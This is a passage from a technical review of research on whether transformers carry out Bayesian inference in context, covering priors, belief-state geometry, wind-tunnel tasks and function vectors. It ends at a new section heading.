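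This is Bayes' rule applied to the two predictors as rival hypotheses about the training data. $\Delta L$ is the average loss of $G$ on training tasks minus that of $M$, so the first term measures how strongly the data favor $M$. For an ideal reasoner, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. The exponent $1-\alpha$ slows this growth to account for networks learning less from each successive step.

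The second term comes from a prior that favors simple predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues obtained the complexity estimates $K_M$ and $K_G$ by writing each predictor as a program, adding any data it needs, and compressing the result with standard software. The memorizing program must include the whole table of training tasks, so $K_M$ grows with $D$.

The formula's only free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on 80 percent of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and held out the rest. They repeated this for 72 settings of context length, task dimension and network width, each with 11 training runs. The formula's predictions came close to those of the transformers. For urns the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.97, for regression the average $R^2$ was also 0.97, and the agreement score for classification averaged 0.92. In every family, the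 calculated weight correlated at 0.98 or more with the measured relative distance. An earlier method that fits a separate weight for every combination of $N$ and $D$ would need more than 900 parameters for many of these settings.

Setting $\eta=0$ gives the training time at which a network crosses from one predictor to the other:

$$N^{*}(D)=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

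More tasks raise the numerator and shrink $\Delta L$, and the exponent is greater than 1, so the crossing time should grow faster than the number of tasks. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the time. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this growth on urns in runs of up to 10 million steps, though the last two crossings came later than the formula predicted.

Raventós and colleagues had measured a different event, the point in training when a network comes closest to ridge regression. They found that the time to reach this point grows roughly as the square root of the number of rules. The two results are compatible if networks trained on more rules take much longer to move away from ridge regression after that point.

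Studies disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues report that more training brings such networks closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this too, in regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, but the distance to the memorizing predictor was shrinking faster. They infer that these networks would eventually specialize as well, but this is an extrapolation, because their runs stopped at 100,000 steps, before that happened. In some other runs, the drift toward the memorizing predictor leveled off well short of it, which the formula does not predict. Gradually decreasing the learning rate sometimes removed the plateau, but the result was sensitive to small changes in the training schedule.

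### Is the weight anywhere inside the network?

The formula does not use the network's weights, and Wurgaft and colleagues say they do not explain how a network would weigh the two predictors. As with the mixture that Panwar and colleagues tested, the outputs do not show whether a network computes the two predictions separately.

The good fit is less informative on this point than it looks, because the researchers fitted the formula on training tasks, where the memorizing and generalizing predictors agree once the context is long enough. The table shows what five reasoners predict for the query 1 when the list contains the slopes −3 and 2. Every example has input 1, and its output equals the slope of the task. The third reasoner averages the first two equally. The fourth has a prior spread around each listed slope with variance 0.375. The fifth starts with equal weights on the memorizing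 and generalizing predictors and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as examples arrive.

| Reasoner | New task (slope 1), 1 example | New task (slope 1), 10 examples | Listed task (slope 2), 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing predictor | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| Average with a fixed weight of one half | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.98 |
| Blurred list | 1.40 | 1.06 | 2.00 |
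| Average with a weight revised by the context | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2.00 |

On the listed task, all five rows are within 0.05 of one another. On the new task, the fixed average and the blurred list agree after one example but differ after ten. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues corresponds to the third row, since its weight depends on $N$ and $D$ but not on the prompt. A Bayesian reasoner who was unsure which prior was right would behave like the fifth row. The rows differ on prompts from new tasks, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work.

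Even a perfect match to the third row would not identify the mechanism. A researcher could look for a component whose removal moves the prediction from 1.40 to 0.80, or an activation that shifts the balance between the two predictors when scaled up. If the size of that effect or activation also followed $\sigma(\eta)$ across checkpoints, the weight would describe something inside the network as well as its behavior.

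### Reading a prior out of generated data

The studies so far compare a network with priors that the researcher proposes. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) instead estimates the prior from the network's own outputs. It points out that comparing average predictions can miss large differences between priors. For example, if the context is $x=(1,1)$, $y=1$, a Gaussian prior and a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts extra probability on coefficients at or near zero, can both give posterior mean weights of $(0.5,0.5)$. Both then predict 0 on average for the query $(1,-1)$, but the distribution of answers has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior.

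Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, works as follows for linear regression.

1. Start from an empty prompt, or from a prompt of interest.
2. Draw a random input, sample an output from the distribution that the network predicts, and add the pair to the prompt.
3. Repeat until the sequence is long, then fit a linear rule to it by least squares. The fitted coefficients are one sample.
4. Run the procedure many times. Samples from the empty prompt approximate the network's implied prior, and samples from a given prompt approximate its implied posterior.

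The justification is a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If a sequence is exchangeable, meaning that its probability does not depend on the order of its elements, then it behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden task and then generated independent examples from it. With a long enough sequence, one can infer the task.

When Aswadi and colleagues' network was trained on only 8 regression rules, its implied prior was concentrated near those rules. After a prompt from one of them, its implied posterior closely matched the memorizing posterior. The samples also reproduced the shift toward the generalizing posterior as the number of training rules increased. At 32 rules, they reproduced the network's early approach to that posterior and its later specialization. For urns, the posterior also shifted with more tasks, although a comparison of predictions at the same prompt length did not show this.

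After a prompt from a new regression rule, the samples matched neither posterior. Aswadi and colleagues give two possible reasons. The network may really depart from both, or its outputs may violate the conditions that the method requires. They do not know which, because a trained network only approximates an exchangeable process and no one has a practical way to check how well. (A related condition, the martingale property, is the basis of a test for language models.)

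Exchangeability also conflicts with the fixed-weight average. Suppose the memorizing predictor is based on a single urn with 90 percent red balls, the generalizing predictor starts from a uniform prior, and each has a weight of one half. The average gives red a probability of 0.7 on the first draw. Red followed by blue has a probability of about 0.152, while blue followed by red has a probability of 0.185. Because the order matters, no prior over urns produces these predictions exactly. A network therefore generally cannot both have an exact implied prior and follow the average exactly, unless one predictor has all the weight. Predictive Monte Carlo needs only a weaker condition, that the sequence becomes exchangeable in the long run, so both descriptions could still be good approximations.

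Aswadi and colleagues write that the method recovers the prior a network has "internalized". The method uses only generated outputs, so the prior it finds is a property of the input-output function. A network could have a well-defined implied prior without storing it in any identifiable place.

### Can a prior be chosen to fit anything?

Psychologists have long debated a similar inference, from behavior that matches a Bayesian model to claims about the mind. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected that much Bayesian modeling tries to explain behavior from rational principles alone and sets mechanisms aside. In their reply to commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), they recommended models that combine rational and mechanistic considerations. Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So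 Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that modelers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that they can make almost any behavior look optimal, and that they rarely compare the result with a non-Bayesian alternative.

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that no experiment could refute Bayesian modeling as a whole, because it is a framework, but that specific Bayesian models make predictions that can fail. They added that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, only less visible ones, and that researchers can measure a prior independently. In one study, for example, the modelers used real-world data on how quantities are distributed to derive the predictions they expected people to make. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that even a successful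 model is weak evidence for its particular prior, because another prior and likelihood would probably fit the data as well. The case studies in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* partly support them, since several probabilistic models often apply to the same task and some published fits depend on choices made after the fact.

The objection is weak against the claim that a particular network matches ridge regression or the memorizing predictor. The researchers wrote the program that generated the data, so they knew both priors and the noise level before training. The objection is stronger against the general claim that the networks are Bayesian. A network that matches the memorizing predictor can be described as Bayesian with a prior over the list of training tasks, one that matches ridge regression as Bayesian with a Gaussian prior, and one in between as uncertain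 between the two priors. Few outcomes on training tasks could therefore have counted against the general claim.

In three classification settings, the compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same size, so the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could not explain why the networks memorized small training sets. The formula fit well after they multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five. Bowers and Davis object to this kind of repair. However, the formula accounts for many training runs with three parameters, and it forecast crossing times beyond the fitted data, as Griffiths and colleagues ask of a model. Wurgaft and colleagues also showed that removing any of the three parameters worsens the fit. But that test compares the formula only with simpler versions of itself, and a non-Bayesian theory in which training finds simple solutions first could predict much the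 same curves.

Predictive Monte Carlo addresses the objection more directly because it measures a network's prior instead of assuming one. It also gave an unexplained mismatch on new regression rules, which shows that the measured prior and posterior can fail to fit either candidate.

These results do not establish the mechanism, and the defenders of Bayesian models agree. Griffiths and colleagues describe work showing that a memory of past examples, activated by their similarity to new data, can approximate Bayesian inference. The proof uses a prior and a likelihood, but the procedure uses only stored examples and similarities. The memorizing predictor has the same structure because it averages stored rules, weighted by how well each fits the context. A transformer could therefore compute it with a table of rules in its weights and a matching step, without representing a prior or a likelihood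 separately. Nobody in these four studies searched the networks for such a table.

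## Tasks with a known posterior: bijections and hidden Markov models

Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, for which they could calculate the exact posterior at every position. They ruled out memorization by drawing a new task for every training sequence from a space too large to cover. In one kind of task, each sequence comes from a new random bijection, a one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves. In another, each comes from a new hidden Markov model, a random process whose visible symbols depend on a state that the observer never sees. They compared transformers with the exact answer mainly by entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. A uniform choice among $n$ options has an entropy of $\log_2 n$.

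There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ bijections of 20 symbols. Training on 150,000 batches of 64 sequences covers about four in every trillion of them, so a network cannot succeed by recalling bijections from training.

### The bijection posterior without bijections

Each sequence lists inputs and their outputs, no input repeats, and the network predicts every output. Suppose it has seen $m$ pairs. Then $(20-m)!$ bijections agree with the context. Assigning the next input to any particular unused output leaves $(19-m)!$ of them, so every unused output has probability

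$$\frac{(19-m)!}{(20-m)!}=\frac{1}{20-m},$$

and every used output has probability zero. The entropy starts at $\log_2 20=4.32$ bits and falls to $\log_2 19=4.25$ bits after one pair. The paper describes the curve as dropping one bit per pair, but the first pair removes only 0.07 bits. The drop reaches a full bit only when the number of candidates goes from two to one.

The formula depends only on which outputs the context has used. A network can therefore produce the exact posterior predictive distribution by giving all 20 symbols the same score, sharply lowering the score of each output it has seen, and applying a softmax. It has to store only 20 yes-or-no values, not a distribution over bijections. It does not need to store which input went with which output, since the context A → B, C → D gives the same prediction for a new input as A → D, C → B.

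Uncertainty about the bijection itself is much larger, starting at $\log_2 20!=61.1$ bits and falling to 56.8 bits after one pair. The experiment measures only the entropy of the next output, so it cannot show whether a network represents the other 57 bits.

A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million weights matched the exact entropy to within 0.003 bits on average. Its predictive distributions were also close to the exact ones, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0008 nats on inputs it had not seen. These results rule out memorization, but the model could still be using the elimination rule, which is exactly right for every bijection.

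Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, made unused outputs unequally likely, so ruling out the used ones is not enough to match the Bayesian prediction. Half of their sequences use a rotation, which adds a constant to the input modulo 16, and the other half use an arbitrary bijection of 16 symbols. If the context is 0 → 3 and 1 → 4, the second pair fits the rotation that adds 3, while a random bijection would match it only one time in 15, so the probability of a rotation rises from 0.5 to 0.94. For the query 2, the Bayesian prediction gives 5 a probability of 0.94, whereas treating all 14 unused outputs as equally likely would give each 0.07.

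A transformer with 2.8 million weights came within 0.12 bits of the Bayesian entropy when the tokens were the integers themselves, which required it to use the pairings. When the researchers relabeled the symbols at random in every sequence and put their order in a header, the network failed, with an error of 1.28 bits, as did networks with up to 316 million weights. With a single relabeling fixed throughout training, the error was 0.009 bits. The networks also succeeded under either encoding when the special class consisted of mappings that undo themselves, which a network can recognize by matching tokens, without arithmetic.

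Relabeling the symbols along with their order does not change the Bayesian problem, and the same answer minimizes the training log loss in all these cases. The failures therefore come from what this architecture learned to compute, which the Bayesian description does not cover.

### Tracking a hidden state

A hidden Markov model has a transition table $T$, which gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another, and an emission table $E$, which gives the probability of each visible symbol in each state. An observer's belief $b_t$ is the posterior probability of each state after $t$ symbols. The forward algorithm updates it one symbol at a time:

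$$b_t(s)\;\propto\;E(o_t\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s\mid s')\,b_{t-1}(s').$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor in front multiplies each state's result by the probability that the state emits the new symbol $o_t$, and a final division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a hidden Markov model has two states and two symbols, A and B. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and it emits A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. Starting from even odds, an A raises the probability of state 1 to 0.8. Before the next symbol, possible transitions lower it to $0.8\cdot0.9+0.2\cdot0.1=0.74$. A second A then raises it to 0.92, while a B lowers it to 0.42. If B comes first and A second, the result is 0.58. Because the order of the symbols matters, a network cannot solve this task by counting them, whereas it can solve the bijection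 task by marking which symbols have already appeared.

Agarwal and colleagues used five states and five symbols. For each sequence, they drew new tables, encoded them in a header and followed them with 20 observations. The paper describes the training target in two ways, as the next symbol and as the posterior over the hidden state. The difference matters for mechanism because a network trained to output state probabilities has to produce the posterior by its final layer, whereas a network trained on symbols might not represent it at all.

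The average entropy error of a nine-layer transformer was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 observations, 0.0125 bits at 30 and 0.029 bits at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise, with no jump at position 20, as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. But the error at 50 observations is about 380 times the error at 20, and the forward algorithm would be equally accurate at both lengths. A network that used only the most recent symbols could also keep working on longer sequences, because the influence of early symbols usually fades within a few steps when the transition tables are random.

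Depth is another reason for doubt. A nine-layer network that makes one update per layer cannot carry a belief through 20 observations. But it could instead compute the belief as a normalized product of matrices, one per symbol. Multiplying the matrices in blocks that double in length takes five rounds for 20 symbols. Most positions would then hold the combined effect of a block of recent symbols for several layers, and a belief only at the end.

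The researchers also trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length, small enough to look Bayesian, but 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50. The two networks had therefore learned quite different computations, even though their outputs on the training distribution were nearly the same.

In another test, they permuted the names of the hidden states in the tables, and accuracy did not change. This adds little, because they drew all the tables from distributions that treat the states alike. A permuted hidden Markov model is exactly as likely in training as the original, so any network that is accurate on average should pass.

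### Four architectures

Agarwal and colleagues ran the same tasks on Mamba, an LSTM, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence in order and keep a running state of fixed size. In Mamba, the current input controls how the state changes more flexibly than in the LSTM. The MLP has no attention or running state, and received the whole context as one long input. Agarwal and colleagues also added a recall task with 16 cue-target pairs, in which the network must return the target for a given cue.

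| Network | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference consists of separable abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief forward as the state changes, and retrieving items by content. The LSTM's success on bijections also supports the elimination account. They say the LSTM succeeds because the task requires only the set of observed outputs, which fits into a fixed-size state.

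The transformer's hidden Markov error in the table is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported above. According to the paper, the two figures come from different transformers with about 2.7 million weights each. Mamba's advantage therefore depends on which transformer it is compared with, and network size alone does not explain results on this task.

Mamba's final-layer activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Mamba has no attention, so its internal steps must differ from a transformer's, even where both closely approximate the same posterior.

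### What the geometry shows

Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages in the transformer's computation. In the first layer, the key vectors of different symbols are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors. In later layers, the query vectors align increasingly with the keys of the remaining candidates. Late in training, the attention outputs spread out along a smooth curve ordered by the posterior's entropy, while the attention patterns hardly change.

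Deleting any single layer raised the bijection error more than tenfold, and deleting one head in the first layer did more damage than deleting any other head. The network therefore needs these parts, but the deletions do not show what the parts compute. The researchers describe the first stage as building a frame of hypotheses, with a slot for each symbol. A network that only masks outputs that have already been used would also have to tell the 20 symbols apart and narrow its attention to the unused ones. The geometry fits this masking rule at least as well as it fits a posterior over bijections.

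The curve ordered by entropy is also ambiguous because it does not separate uncertainty from position. In the bijection task, the entropy after $m$ pairs is $\log_2(20-m)$, so every sequence has the same entropy at the same position. Hidden Markov models would separate uncertainty and position, because their entropy differs between sequences at the same position.

### An uncertainty axis in language models

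Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for the same structures in pretrained language models. They collected the last token's final-layer value vectors for each prompt, then found the direction along which these vectors varied most. Position along this direction correlated with the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. On mixed prompts the rank correlation, ignoring its arbitrary sign, was 0.32 for Pythia-410M, 0.34 for Phi-2 and 0.59 for Llama-3.2-1B. On mathematics prompts it was 0.14, 0.16 and 0.51.

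They then gave five models prompts with up to eight labeled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to label, and compared the results with a simple Bayesian model of the labels. In four of the models, position along the axis had a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80 with the Bayesian entropy. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose attention compresses keys and values, the correlation was 0.03. Shuffling the labels or removing the examples eliminated the movement along the axis, so prompt length alone does not explain it. The models' own entropies differed from the Bayesian entropy by 0.23 to 0.59 bits. This is a rough match, since a choice between two labels has at most one bit of entropy.

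To test whether the axis matters, the researchers removed it from Pythia-410M by replacing a value vector $v$ with $v-(v\cdot u)\,u$, where $u$ is a unit vector along the axis. Doing this at five layers at once reduced the correlation between the axis and the model's entropy from 0.27 to 0.07, but Pythia's error against the Bayesian model and its correlation with that model changed by less than 1 percent. Removing a random axis left the geometry intact and slightly improved the calibration.

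The intervention deletes the component that the correlation measures, so the correlation was almost certain to drop. The unchanged behavior is more informative, because it is evidence against the idea that Pythia's label predictions depend on this direction in the value vectors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis is a "representational trace" of inference, and that the experiment rules out a bottleneck along one axis or several.

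That conclusion is too broad. The cut removed one direction from the value vectors at each of five layers but left the residual stream untouched, so the same information could reach the output by other routes. The axis was also only weakly related to the model's entropy at the start, with a correlation of 0.27, or about 7 percent of the variance. Pythia's error was already 0.44 bits before the cut, so there was not much accurate Bayesian behavior to lose. Because the outputs barely changed, the null result does not count against a Bayesian description of them, but it leaves open which internal quantities produce them.

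### Belief-state geometry

Another line of work looks for a representation of the belief inside the transformer. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol of one fixed hidden Markov model. The transformers learned that model's probability tables in their weights and had to infer only the current state from the context. With three hidden states, a belief is a probability distribution that can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs reachable by different sequences form a fractal in this triangle.

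A linear map fitted from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the exact beliefs reproduced the fractal. The fit improved during training and also worked on data left out of the regression. A map fitted after shuffling the beliefs across sequences sent every point to the center of the triangle.

In Mess3 the belief and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so a map from the network's activations to one also gives the other. A second process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 distinct beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities, so the two can be tested separately. Distances between beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, and distances between next-symbol probabilities explained 31 percent. The map to beliefs worked only on the activations of all layers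 joined together.

A transformer can predict well without this linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-chosen weights that solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Finding linear representations of the beliefs in trained networks therefore gives evidence about mechanism that we could not get from the outputs alone. But a network can represent a belief without having computed it by Bayes' rule, and Shai and colleagues note that they did not test for a circuit that performs the updates.

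Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a transformer with a single layer could approximate the belief. Attention adds up contributions from all positions in parallel, so it cannot run the forward algorithm step by step. It can start from the long-run probabilities $\pi$ and add a separate correction for each symbol $o_i$:

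$$\bar b_t=\pi+\sum_{i\le t}\bigl[\,p(\text{state}_t\mid o_i)-\pi\,\bigr].$$

Each term is the amount by which that symbol alone would change the observer's belief about the present state. In the two-state example, an A at the current position adds 0.3 to the probability of state 1, and an A one position earlier adds 0.24. For the sequence A, A the total is $0.5+0.3+0.24=1.04$, which is not a valid probability; the exact belief is 0.92. For A, B the sum is 0.44 and the exact belief is 0.42. The feed-forward layer then has to map the sums to the correct beliefs.

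This account makes specific predictions about the network's internals. For Mess3, the influence of a symbol should be multiplied by $1-3x$ with each further position, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With $x=0.15$ the factor is 0.55, and the trained attention weights decayed at about that rate. The activations after attention also matched the fractal that the sum predicts, which differs from the fractal of exact beliefs.

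When $x$ exceeds one third, the factor is negative and the correction should alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head is not enough. Single-head networks performed worse in this case. Adding a second head produced the predicted pattern, with one head handling the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

This is the most detailed mechanistic evidence from these tasks, since it ties attention weights, value vectors and activations to a formula derived from the data source. It also shows that a network can be near-Bayesian without running the forward algorithm. Piotrowski and colleagues did not work out how the feed-forward layer produces the bending. The sum matched the activations closely when each state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range.

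### Changing the belief inside the network

A linear map can decode a belief from a network's activations even if the network does not use that belief. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars* on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They shifted the activations to encode a different belief and checked whether the output moved to the prediction for that belief. Shifts along the directions of the ordinary least-squares map had almost no effect on the output, although this map decoded beliefs best. More than 90 percent of its squared weight lay on one direction in which the activations hardly varied.

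Although a map fitted with a ridge penalty decoded beliefs with about 40 times the squared error of a least-squares map, shifting activations along the ridge map's directions steered the output more accurately, with a squared error of 0.002 compared with 0.214. Activations that carry the belief therefore drive the output. But the researchers intervened at the last stage before the output, in a process where the belief and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other. The activations there may have represented only the network's prediction.

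Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the search for belief states to six open language models, which had to infer both the process and its current state from 20,000 symbols in a prompt. Across 40 hidden Markov models, linear maps from the activations recovered the beliefs with $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the exact next-symbol probabilities did.

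They also overwrote the activations at the last ten positions with activations for another belief. In the later layers, this moved the output toward the prediction for the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not. Balcells and colleagues point out that next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the part of the belief that determines these probabilities could account for the whole effect on the output. They could change the rest of the belief without changing the next-symbol probabilities, but did not establish whether this affects later predictions.

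The results also vary between models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports decoding the belief from OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, but failing to steer the model's output even by replacing the full residual-stream activation.

### Changing the source

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) changed the data rather than the network. They compared a trained transformer with the Bayesian predictor that knows the family of sources and the prior but not the parameters of the current sequence. They first calculated how this predictor would respond to a change in the data, then measured how the transformer, with its weights fixed, responded to the same change.

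In one family, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, one from each of two independent eight-symbol processes. A network that has learned this structure needs to estimate only two 8-by-8 transition tables instead of one 64-by-64 table. The researchers then permuted the 64 labels, so that the tokens no longer split into independent pairs. The Bayesian predictor still assumes that they do, so its loss stays above that of a predictor that knows the true source, however long the sequence is. In one setting, this excess loss was predicted to be 2.237 bits per token in the long run. After 1,024 tokens it was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer.

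The remaining tests also gave close agreement:

- **A change partway through.** New tables for both processes after 256 tokens should cost exactly twice as much as a new table for one. Twice the cost of one change was 0.345 bits, and the measured cost of two was 0.350.
- **A token's first appearance.** The Bayesian predictor uses evidence from other tokens only if the family makes them informative. The transformers did the same, and stayed within 0.015 bits of it.
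- **Copying.** Raising the probability of whatever followed a token earlier helps only in some sources. In one of these, token order was worth 0.262 bits to the Bayesian predictor after 64 tokens and 0.263 bits to the transformer.

The label test is more informative than a good match on ordinary sequences because its sequences are very rare under the training prior. Matching the Bayesian predictor on them therefore has almost no effect on the training loss, and a network that predicted typical data accurately by some other method could easily have failed the test. The doubling result is weaker evidence, since any predictor that handles the two processes separately and in the same way would produce it.

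Size again affected which Bayesian predictor a network resembled. When the pairing of labels changed from sequence to sequence, the networks had to infer it from the context. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks had losses of 0.134 and 0.143 bits, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for a predictor that assumes a pairing exists.

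Feder and Urbanke state that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". They note that the Bayesian prediction splits into two steps, collecting statistics from the context and converting them into a forecast. For a simple Markov source, the statistics are counts of what followed the current token, and adding one to each count and normalizing gives the forecast. They suggest that attention collects the statistics and the feed-forward layers learn the conversion. Their experiments measure losses, so they do not test whether the trained networks divide the work this way.

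## Function vectors and the use of depth

Researchers have intervened on language models' activations to separate two steps like those Feder and Urbanke proposed, summarizing the context and then using the summary. They found function vectors, also called task vectors, which are internal activations that carry the task a model has inferred from its context. A researcher can copy these vectors into the model's activations while it processes another input.

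### Moving a task from one prompt to another

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a language model completes with "Yellow". It proposes that the early layers compress the examples into a vector at the last arrow and that the later layers apply this vector to the query. An ordinary run cannot test this, because the early layers can also read the query and the later layers can also read the examples, so the paper splits the run in two.

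1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and save the activation at the last arrow after a chosen middle layer.
2. Run the model on the real query and an arrow alone, "Corn →", and overwrite the arrow's activation after the same layer with the saved one.

Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Runs without the transplant reached only 10 to 20 percent. The saved activation comes from a run with a different query, so it cannot hold the answer. It behaves like the transplanted slope in the doubling example.

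Hendel and colleagues also transplanted a vector from one task into prompts whose examples showed another. When the examples changed present-tense verbs to past tense and the vector came from a task that produces "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. The rates for two other pairs of tasks were 77 and 78 percent. The later layers therefore relied mainly on the vector even when they had access to the examples.

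Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the vector to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the example labels, so that the context no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. They measured that head's contribution by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 448 heads, the ten heads with the largest average effect were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the example outputs. The function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs.

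Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten intact examples.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
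| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "The word 'x', means", with a real word in place of x, adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which the model produced an antonym from 1.5 to 55.2 percent.

Function vectors do more than make a class of output words, such as the names of capitals, more likely. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing vectors that favored the same top 100 words as the originals. With the constructed vectors, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 58.1 percent for capitals and from 48.2 to 4.8 percent for antonyms, so the favored words explain part of the effect on some tasks and almost none on others. Adding the original vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point still have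 to compute the answer.

These experiments are much stronger evidence about mechanism than a match in outputs, because they show that one activation is enough to induce a task. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show how the model forms the vector. Both groups mostly used simple tasks with short answers.

### Which heads matter

Before the work on function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head on both behaviors and took the top 2 percent on each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap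 was 5 to 15 percent.

The scores were still correlated. The top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many induction heads also removes heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion weights, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on ten-example prompts much more than removing induction heads, which did about as little harm as removing random heads.

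The selection method favors this result somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but chose induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. However, they scored the heads on one set of tasks and tested the removals on another, which shows that the same heads serve many tasks. Earlier studies credited induction heads partly because they instead measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of ordinary text than at the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the gap shrank as models grew.

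In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism.

### What the vector encodes

A transplanted vector could hold the model's single best guess about the task, or it could hold a probability for each possible task. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied the question in small transformers trained on a fixed list of tasks, such as predicting the rolls of biased dice. They defined a vector $\theta_k$ for each training task $k$ as the average hidden state after a long context from that task, minus the average over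 all tasks. At any point in a shorter context, they describe the hidden state as

$$h_t\approx \mu_t+\sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average at that position and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ approximate the posterior probabilities of the tasks. If two dice have posterior probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the task part of the state lies 35 percent of the way from the first die's vector to the second's. This is a possible internal form for the memorizing predictor.

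Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer blocks can compute the Bayesian prediction from such a state, but testing whether a trained network's later layers do this requires an intervention.

For dice not in the training list, networks trained on enough different dice used directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. The vectors for three training dice span at most a plane, but the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways, so a network with a smooth map from state to prediction cannot predict new dice accurately if all its states stay in that plane.

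### Layers as successive measurements

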